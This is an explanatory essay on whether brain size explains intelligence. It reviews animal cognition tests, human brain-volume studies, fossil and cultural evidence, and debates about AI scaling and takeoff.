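The cylinder task is too easy to rank the best performers. Ravens and chimpanzees both scored 100%, so it can't show whether one has much more self-control than the other. It also measures a very basic ability, suppressing a useless movement. In *The comparative science of "self-control"*, the psychologist Michael Beran objects that MacLean's tasks never required an animal to give up a small reward now for a larger one later, which is what researchers usually mean by self-control.

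Experience also affects the scores, because an animal that has never encountered a transparent wall may bump into it without knowing what it is. Four of the seven bird species in MacLean's study, including zebra finches and orange-winged amazon parrots, improved over their ten trials, which suggests they were still learning about the cylinder. The ravens, crows and jackdaws had grown up with transparent objects and didn't improve. Some of their few errors weren't really failures of self-control, because the birds were nudging the cylinder or inspecting how it was attached. A 2017 paper is titled "Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?"

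The A-not-B task has worse problems. Each animal had only one test trial. Kabadayi and colleagues also point out that searching under a third container counted as a failure of self-control, although the animal had never found food there and so had no habit to resist. In another experiment, New Caledonian crows did better on the task after learning to follow the movements of human hands, so an animal can fail because it wasn't watching the experimenter.

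The tests of GPT-3 raised a similar difficulty, since the model's score depended on how the tester worded the prompt. The problem is harder to solve with animals, because a test also has to suit their bodies, senses and interest in the reward. For example, a test that uses food in a cylinder would not give comparable results for a wild pilot whale and a monkey.

Testing animals on many tasks makes the quirks of any one apparatus matter less. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports tests of hand-raised ravens on a broad set of problems adapted from tests for apes, covering quantities, causes, communication and learning from others. The ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on most of them. The cylinder result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, although the study tested only eight ravens.

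Researchers can also avoid laboratory tests by collecting reports of new behaviour in the wild, such as a bird eating an unfamiliar food or reaching food in a new way. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which bird species with more neurons in the pallium produced more of these innovations. The counts need careful correction because people watch some species much more than others, but unlike some laboratory tests, they don't depend on whether a bird understands transparent barriers such as glass.

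### Brain size and test scores among people

Comparing people avoids many of these problems, since everyone can take the same test. Researchers measure brain volume with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and calculate its correlation with test scores, a number that runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two have no linear relation.

In *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (2015), Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence. Earlier reviews had overestimated the correlation because studies with strong results were more likely to be published. In 2022, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues analyzed data from more than 26,000 people, trying many defensible ways of choosing and combining the studies. The estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, but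 most were in the mid-0.20s, and the overall estimate was again 0.24.

The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for. The table converts the correlations, using the usual IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The last column gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain has the higher score:

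| Correlation | Variance accounted for | IQ points per standard deviation of brain volume | Chance that the larger brain has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 1.5 | 53% |
| 0.19 | 4% | 2.9 | 56% |
| 0.24 | 6% | 3.6 | 58% |
| 0.37 | 14% | 5.6 | 62% |

Brain size is therefore almost useless for estimating an individual's IQ. Among people with the same brain volume, scores would have a standard deviation of 14.6 points, compared with 15 in the whole population.

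The second row comes from *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (2019). Nave, Jung and colleagues analysed brain scans and test scores from 13,608 British adults, more than in all previous studies combined. They published their plan in advance so that they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the best result. After they allowed for age, sex, height, social background and ancestry, brain size had a correlation of 0.19 with reasoning scores and 0.12 with education. The reasoning test had 13 questions in two minutes, and such a short test gives noisy scores, which weaken any correlation. If people's scores on two sittings of the test correlate at about 0.65, correcting for the noise raises 0.19 to 0.19/√0.65, or about 0.24, in line with the other studies.

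The correlation between brain size and ability could be as low as 0.24 even if size had a large effect, because people's brains differ so little in size. The standard deviation of brain volume is only about 8% of the average, while AI models differ in training compute by factors of millions. In the Chinchilla formula, an 8% increase in compute lowers the reducible loss by only 1.2%. If a company trained thousands of models whose compute varied that little, differences in data and methods would account for most of the variation in their abilities, even though compute has a large effect over a wider range. The finding that size accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's ability is good evidence against the claim that size explains why one person is smarter than another, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if brains doubled in size.

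### Comparing brothers and sisters

Larger brains might be correlated with higher scores without causing them. Children in richer families, for example, may have better food, which helps the brain grow, and also better schools. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) compared siblings to check for this. Siblings grow up in the same home, so differences between families can't explain why one sibling has both the larger brain and the higher score.

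Among 1,022 people who had brain scans, the correlation between brain size and ability within families was 0.18 after correction for measurement error. In a second group of 2,698 people, the correlation using head circumference was 0.19. Earlier studies of siblings had found no relation, but each had fewer than 100 participants. A study of 80 people would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.18 more than half the time.

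The correlation between brain size and ability is nearly as large within families as among unrelated people, so family background can account for only a small part of it. Lee and colleagues also compared genetic studies of head size and of education. Genetic variants linked to a larger head tended to be linked to more education too, but many of the variants linked to education were not linked to head size. We would expect this if a larger brain were one of many causes of success at school. But a gene could still affect brain size and ability separately, and a childhood illness could reduce both in only one sibling.

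This is the best evidence that size has some causal effect among people, but it doesn't show that extra neurons produce the effect. Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues found in 2015 that mice with larger brains did not have more neurons. If the same is true of people, brain size may be related to ability within our species for a different reason than it is across species.

### Men's and women's brains

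Men have larger brains than women on average. *Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain* (Ritchie, Cox and colleagues, 2018) found average volumes of about 1,234 cubic centimetres for men and 1,116 for women in scans of 5,216 British adults, a difference of roughly 1.25 standard deviations. At 3.6 IQ points per standard deviation of brain volume, men would score 4.5 points higher on average, but Deaner notes that there are no consistent sex differences in IQ.

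Men and women have equal average scores on some IQ tests partly because psychologists removed or balanced questions that favoured one sex. On tests without this adjustment, men score higher on average on some abilities, such as mentally rotating shapes, and women on others, such as remembering words. Neither pattern looks like the general advantage that a larger brain should bring.

Men's larger bodies probably account for some of the difference in brain volume. With the exponent of 0.27 from *A farewell to EQ*, a body that is a fifth heavier goes with a brain about 5% larger, which is around half of the difference. Ritchie and colleagues also found that women's cortex is slightly thicker on average, which might compensate for some of the smaller volume, though nobody has shown that it does.

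Neuron counts don't resolve the puzzle. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that studies found no sex difference in these counts, but one study it covers, Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997), estimated an average of 23 billion cortical neurons in men and 19 billion in women. If that is right, a substantial difference in the number of cortical neurons makes no clear difference to intelligence among people, even though this number is supposed to explain our advantage over elephants.

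### People with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere (half of the upper brain) in children with severe epilepsy that drugs can't control. Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004) followed 71 of these children in *The cognitive outcome of hemispherectomy in 71 children*. Most of the children's test scores changed little between the operation and the follow-up, often years later. Many children keep or regain language even after losing the left hemisphere, which does most of the language processing in most adults.

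Children who have had a hemisphere removed are weaker evidence against the importance of brain size than they first seem. The hemisphere that surgeons remove is already badly damaged, and its seizures disrupt the healthy one, so the child may lose little useful tissue and have fewer seizures. Many of the children had low test scores both before and after the operation. They usually still have one weak hand and lose half of their field of vision.

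The correlation among people would predict a loss of 22 IQ points, rather than a collapse, from losing half the brain's volume, which is a drop of about six standard deviations at 3.6 points each. That estimate extends too far beyond normal brains to be trusted, but it shows that a child can do well with one hemisphere even if size matters as much as the studies suggest. The operations rule out a strict proportion between tissue and ability. They also show that age matters, because young children usually recover language far better than adults who lose the same part of the brain.

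## What brain size cannot explain about human intelligence

Smoking explains most lung cancer, rather than just correlating with it, because the evidence passes three tests. There is a mechanism, since chemicals in smoke damage the DNA of lung cells. There is a dose-response relation, since heavier smokers get more cancer. And when people quit but otherwise live much as before, their risk falls. If scale explains intelligence, the evidence for it should pass similar tests.

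The evidence that larger brains cause greater intelligence is incomplete. Extra neurons could store more memories and let more regions specialize, but nobody can name a computation that a human cortex does and a chimpanzee's is too small to do. Primates with larger brains tend to score higher, but ravens don't fit this pattern. Isolating the effect of brain size is hardest, because species with different brains also have different bodies, diets and childhoods. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues came close in 2013 by breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains. After two generations, the two groups' brains differed in size by about 9%, and large-brained females did better than small-brained ones on a test of learning about numbers. But breeding could also have changed how the fishes' brains were wired.

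The effect of size is much easier to measure in neural networks than in brains, because researchers can train the same design at many sizes. Prediction error falls along a regular curve as the networks get larger. Theorists still disagree about whether the slope of that curve comes from the data or from the learner.

How much scale explains depends on which two systems we compare. GPT-3 was essentially a much larger GPT-2, so scale is a good explanation of why it could do more, but scale can't explain why a Transformer outperforms an LSTM trained with the same compute. The difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees could come mainly from scale, as in the first case, or from how their brains are organized, as in the second.

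### The argument from human evolution

Our own history seems to show how much scale can do:

1. Over the last few million years, our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size.
2. Over the same period, human abilities grew enormously.
3. The larger brains caused the growth in ability.
4. So a moderate increase in the scale of a mind can bring a huge jump in what it can do.

The first premise is secure. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) puts the increase in brain size at more than threefold. The second premise is true of humanity as a whole, which has landed on the Moon, but it is much less obvious for a single person without teachers, books or tools. Most of the dispute is about the third premise.

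AI forecasters have argued over the evolution of human intelligence since at least 2008, because it may show how suddenly AI could overtake people. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses it to argue for rapid progress in AI, but he thinks people differ from chimpanzees mostly in their brains' algorithms rather than in brain size. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough to turn an early ancestor into a human, it would probably have happened much sooner.

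By Yudkowsky's figures, human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees', and he sees no sign that each improvement in intelligence took evolution much longer than the one before. Large gains in intelligence therefore don't always require exponentially more hardware. An AI that could improve its own algorithms might make such gains on existing computers, and each gain would help it find the next.

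He also argues that size and algorithms helped each other. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking had little value, natural selection would have favored the saving and the brain would have shrunk. Instead brains grew, so he concludes that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. This is plausible, and Transformers show the same pattern, since their advantage over older networks grows with compute. But brains could also have grown without better algorithms, because cooking and meat made energy easier to get or because there was more worth learning.

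In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson argues that the key human advantage is culture, which lets people accumulate one another's insights. In his account, language made copying more precise, and free hands gave people more use for what they copied. Culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, so a modest change in the brain could have had enormous effects by carrying our ancestors past that threshold. Hanson concludes, "No big architectural advantages are needed to explain human domination."

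Yudkowsky replies that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. He accepts that any credit given to writing and large populations for nuclear weapons must be subtracted from the credit given to individual brains. But if science needs both a capable brain and accumulated knowledge, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Estimates of AI progress have the same problem when a method's benefit depends on how much compute is used.

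The jump may also have been so sudden because evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture, so a few simple changes might have made them much better at all three. The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes this argument in a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020). He argues that progress in AI should be smoother, because developers are always trying to make useful systems and should find such changes early.

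Ngo isn't convinced that developers would find them, since the field largely dismissed neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. He also points out that culture can improve abruptly when the ability to learn improves gradually. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, a chain of learners fails at the tenth copy on average. At 95% it fails at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. A group of slightly better learners can therefore keep far more of what it discovers.

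None of these writers relies on the tripling itself. Yudkowsky emphasizes algorithms, Hanson culture, and Christiano what evolution was selecting for.

### Toddlers compared with apes

If larger brains made people better at thinking in general, young children should beat apes on every kind of problem. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks, lasting three to five hours in total, to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as the experimenter moved it. Others were social, such as solving a puzzle after watching someone else solve it.

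| Share of answers correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding goals and attention | 65% | 40% | 36% |

At that age a child's brain is already nearly three times the size of an adult chimpanzee's, yet the children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people don't simply have more general intelligence. They think children have special skills for learning from others, and later use them to acquire most other human abilities.

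The tie on the physical tasks depends heavily on one task, using a stick to reach a reward, in which 74% of chimpanzees succeeded and only 23% of children. Children did better than chimpanzees on the other three tasks about causes. Each participant had just one attempt at the stick task, but it counts as much as tasks with up to 15 trials. Without it, the children's physical average rises to about 73% and the chimpanzees' falls to about 67%. Herrmann and colleagues mention the possibility that people are better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

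Age also complicates the comparison. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were two and a half, so the chimpanzees had had four times as long to learn about objects. A child who does as well as they do may learn faster.

The social difference is larger and harder to explain away, although humans designed and ran the tests. About half of it comes from the three trials that tested learning by watching. Without those trials, the social average would be 68% for the children and 48% for the chimpanzees. Shyness probably doesn't explain the difference, because the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects.

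Dogs provide further evidence that social skill doesn't depend on brain size alone. Herrmann and colleagues cite studies in which dogs did worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. A dog's brain is about a fifth the size of a chimpanzee's, but people have bred dogs to live with them for thousands of years.

### Knowledge that builds up over generations

Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope treats this as the main difference between animals and people, who pass on what they learn as well as their genes. Each generation can add to what it received, a process called cumulative culture, which can give a group skills that none of its members could have invented.

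Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, describe what it takes to survive in the central Arctic. Hunters needed short, heavy bows but had only driftwood, horn and antler to make them from, so they lashed a web of animal sinew to the back of each bow to keep it from breaking. They lit and heated snow houses with stone lamps that burned seal fat through a wick of moss. A clever person could perhaps work out one of these techniques, but would freeze long before working out all of them.

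In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships at King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for centuries. His men had a library, food for three years and brains the same size as the Inuit's, but all of them died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903 and survived, having learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Franklin had 129 men and Amundsen a crew of seven. This part of the Arctic can feed only small groups, so Franklin's men might have starved even with the right skills.

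The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland lost and regained the ability to make important tools within about 40 years, far too quickly for a change in brain size to be responsible. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people, who knew how to make kayaks, fishing spears, and bows and arrows. The survivors remembered these tools but couldn't recreate them, and the population fell. Around 1862 visitors from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and the population grew.

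In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) use the term "collective brain" for a network of people who learn from one another. A larger group has more chances to come up with a good idea and is less likely to lose a rare skill when someone dies. Connections between groups also help, because most inventions combine older ones. In American patent records from 1880 to 1940, people with the same surname produced more patents when they lived in counties with a greater mixture of backgrounds. But too much connection can lead everyone to adopt an early solution and stop developing alternatives. Electric cars made up over a third of American car production in 1900 but largely disappeared after Henry Ford introduced the cheap Model T in 1908.

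On this account, scale still matters, but much of human ability comes from the number of connected people and the knowledge they have accumulated, rather than from the number of neurons each person has.

### Why culture needs a capable brain

Culture can't be the whole explanation, because other animals don't acquire human culture when they have the chance. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned dozens or even hundreds of signs, but nothing like the grammar of a three-year-old. A stranded explorer lacks the local culture and a home-raised chimpanzee lacks a human brain, so neither can do what a Netsilik adult can. Vaesen (2012), in *From individual cognition to populational culture*, likewise argues that human tool use takes higher social and non-social ability, while conceding that individual ability doesn't fully explain how culture accumulates.

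Brains and culture may have driven each other's evolution. Muthukrishna and colleagues built mathematical models of the two evolving together. A larger brain can hold more of what others know, and it becomes more valuable as useful knowledge accumulates. Markov and Markov (2020) simulated a similar process in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* and found that it could occur in a social species whose members occasionally invent useful but mentally demanding behaviour.

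These simulations show that runaway growth is possible, but not that it happened to our ancestors. If it did, large brains were partly an effect of culture, whereas the third premise assumes that causation runs in only one direction. Henrich and Muthukrishna go further and suggest that natural selection favoured our extra 56 billion neurons for learning from others and teaching them, rather than for solving problems on our own.

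### The evidence from fossils

Extinct relatives of ours had brains of very different sizes, and archaeologists have found some of what they left behind:

| | When they lived | Brain volume | Evidence of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000–60,000 years ago | about 420 cm³ | Stone tools, butchered animals |
| *Homo naledi* | 335,000–236,000 years ago | 465–610 cm³ | Disputed claims of burial, fire and engraving |
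| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million–110,000 years ago | 550–1,250 cm³ | Hand axes, some use of fire |
| Modern humans | since about 300,000 years ago | about 1,350 cm³ on average | Everything from stone tools to spacecraft |
| Neanderthals | 400,000–40,000 years ago | 1,200–1,750 cm³ | Spears, regular use of fire, glue made from birch bark |

Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, but left no sign of technology that kept improving as ours did. This is evidence, though not decisive, that brain size alone doesn't explain human intelligence. Neanderthals were heavily built and may have needed more brain tissue to control their bodies. They also seem to have lived in small, scattered groups, so if the collective brain account is right, their progress would have been slow even if each of them was as clever as we are.

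At the other extreme, *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's and apparently made stone tools. Researchers disagree about whether it hunted the island's dwarf elephants or scavenged them. Later dating suggests that modern humans made the fires that early reports attributed to it. If its ancestors were *Homo erectus*, as some researchers think, its brain may have shrunk while keeping much of its earlier organization.

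The team that found *Homo naledi* bones deep in a South African cave makes a bolder claim, arguing that the species buried its dead, lit fires and engraved the walls. Critics reply that the bodies could have reached the chambers in other ways, and that nobody has dated the engravings or shown who made them. If the team is right, a brain less than half the size of ours was enough for behaviour that most archaeologists had attributed only to large-brained humans. For now, the tools from Flores are better evidence that a small brain can support complex behaviour.

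Rapid technical change also came long after large brains. Skulls from 300,000 years ago held brains of modern size. *Storage of Information and Its Implications for Human Development* traces beads, pigments and similar objects back about as far, but specialized tools, figurines and cave paintings became common only around 50,000 years ago. Some archaeologists see a sudden change in human minds at that point, while others see a gradual development that began in Africa and think denser populations helped produce the later burst.

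Early writing developed without any growth in human brain size. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) analysed rows of marks that hunter-gatherers in central Europe made more than 40,000 years ago. The marks could carry about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, the record-keeping signs that came before writing in Mesopotamia. Protocuneiform appeared over 30,000 years later and became considerably richer within a few centuries, as cities grew and their officials had to keep track of grain and workers.

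Changes that brain size doesn't capture may explain part of this delay. Early modern human skulls were longer and lower than ours and reached their present rounded shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The brain's organization could have been changing throughout that time, even though its volume was not.

### What else changed along with size

People take much longer to grow up than other apes do. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* lists changes that accompanied the tripling of brain size, including a new stage of middle childhood, relatively premature birth and many years of life after reproduction. More of a human baby's brain growth happens outside the womb, where people talk to it, and the child has grandparents to learn from. In AI terms, evolution lengthened training and improved the data while enlarging the network.

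The brain's wiring also changed as humans evolved. *Evolution of the human brain* notes that the brain's architecture and the time its signals take limit what it can process. The arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres, connects regions at the front and side of the brain that people use for language. It reaches much further into the side of the brain in people than in chimpanzees, and counting neurons would not reveal this difference.

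Most human proteins are nearly identical to those of chimpanzees, so many of the important genetic differences probably affect when and where genes are active. Humans also have a few genes that chimpanzees lack. When researchers put one of them, SRGAP2C, into mice, synapses develop more slowly and neurons end up with more synapses. The human cortex also develops slowly. The gene changes how neurons connect without having to add neurons.

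Language may have made the largest difference, because it allows people to learn about things they have never seen. Its origin is also the hardest to trace, since speech leaves no fossils. Without a date for it, nobody can say whether language was a cause or a result of larger brains.

### What scale still explains

Tripling a model's size is a small increase by the standards of AI. With the published Chinchilla constants, tripling the parameters removes about 31% of the loss that comes from limited size and leaves the loss from limited data unchanged. Brains may gain much more from added size, but if they resemble neural networks even loosely, a threefold increase on its own wouldn't produce the difference between cracking nuts with a stone and landing on the Moon.

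Still, the extra tissue must have been useful. It takes a lot of energy and makes birth more dangerous, so brains wouldn't have kept growing for two million years without some benefit. No small-brained animal has built up a culture anything like ours, so a large brain may well be necessary for one. Size would then help explain why people and chimpanzees differ, along with wiring, childhood and language. But it would explain almost nothing about why people today can do so much more than people 50,000 years ago.

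To find out how much size contributes by itself, researchers would have to enlarge an animal's brain and change as little else as possible. They have begun to do this with ARHGAP11B, a gene found only in humans and our extinct relatives, which increases the number of cells that produce neurons. Mice with the gene grew a larger cortex and did better on a test of flexible memory. In 2020, marmoset monkey fetuses with the gene also developed a larger and more folded cortex. The researchers ended those pregnancies before birth for ethical reasons, so nobody knows whether the monkeys would have been smarter.
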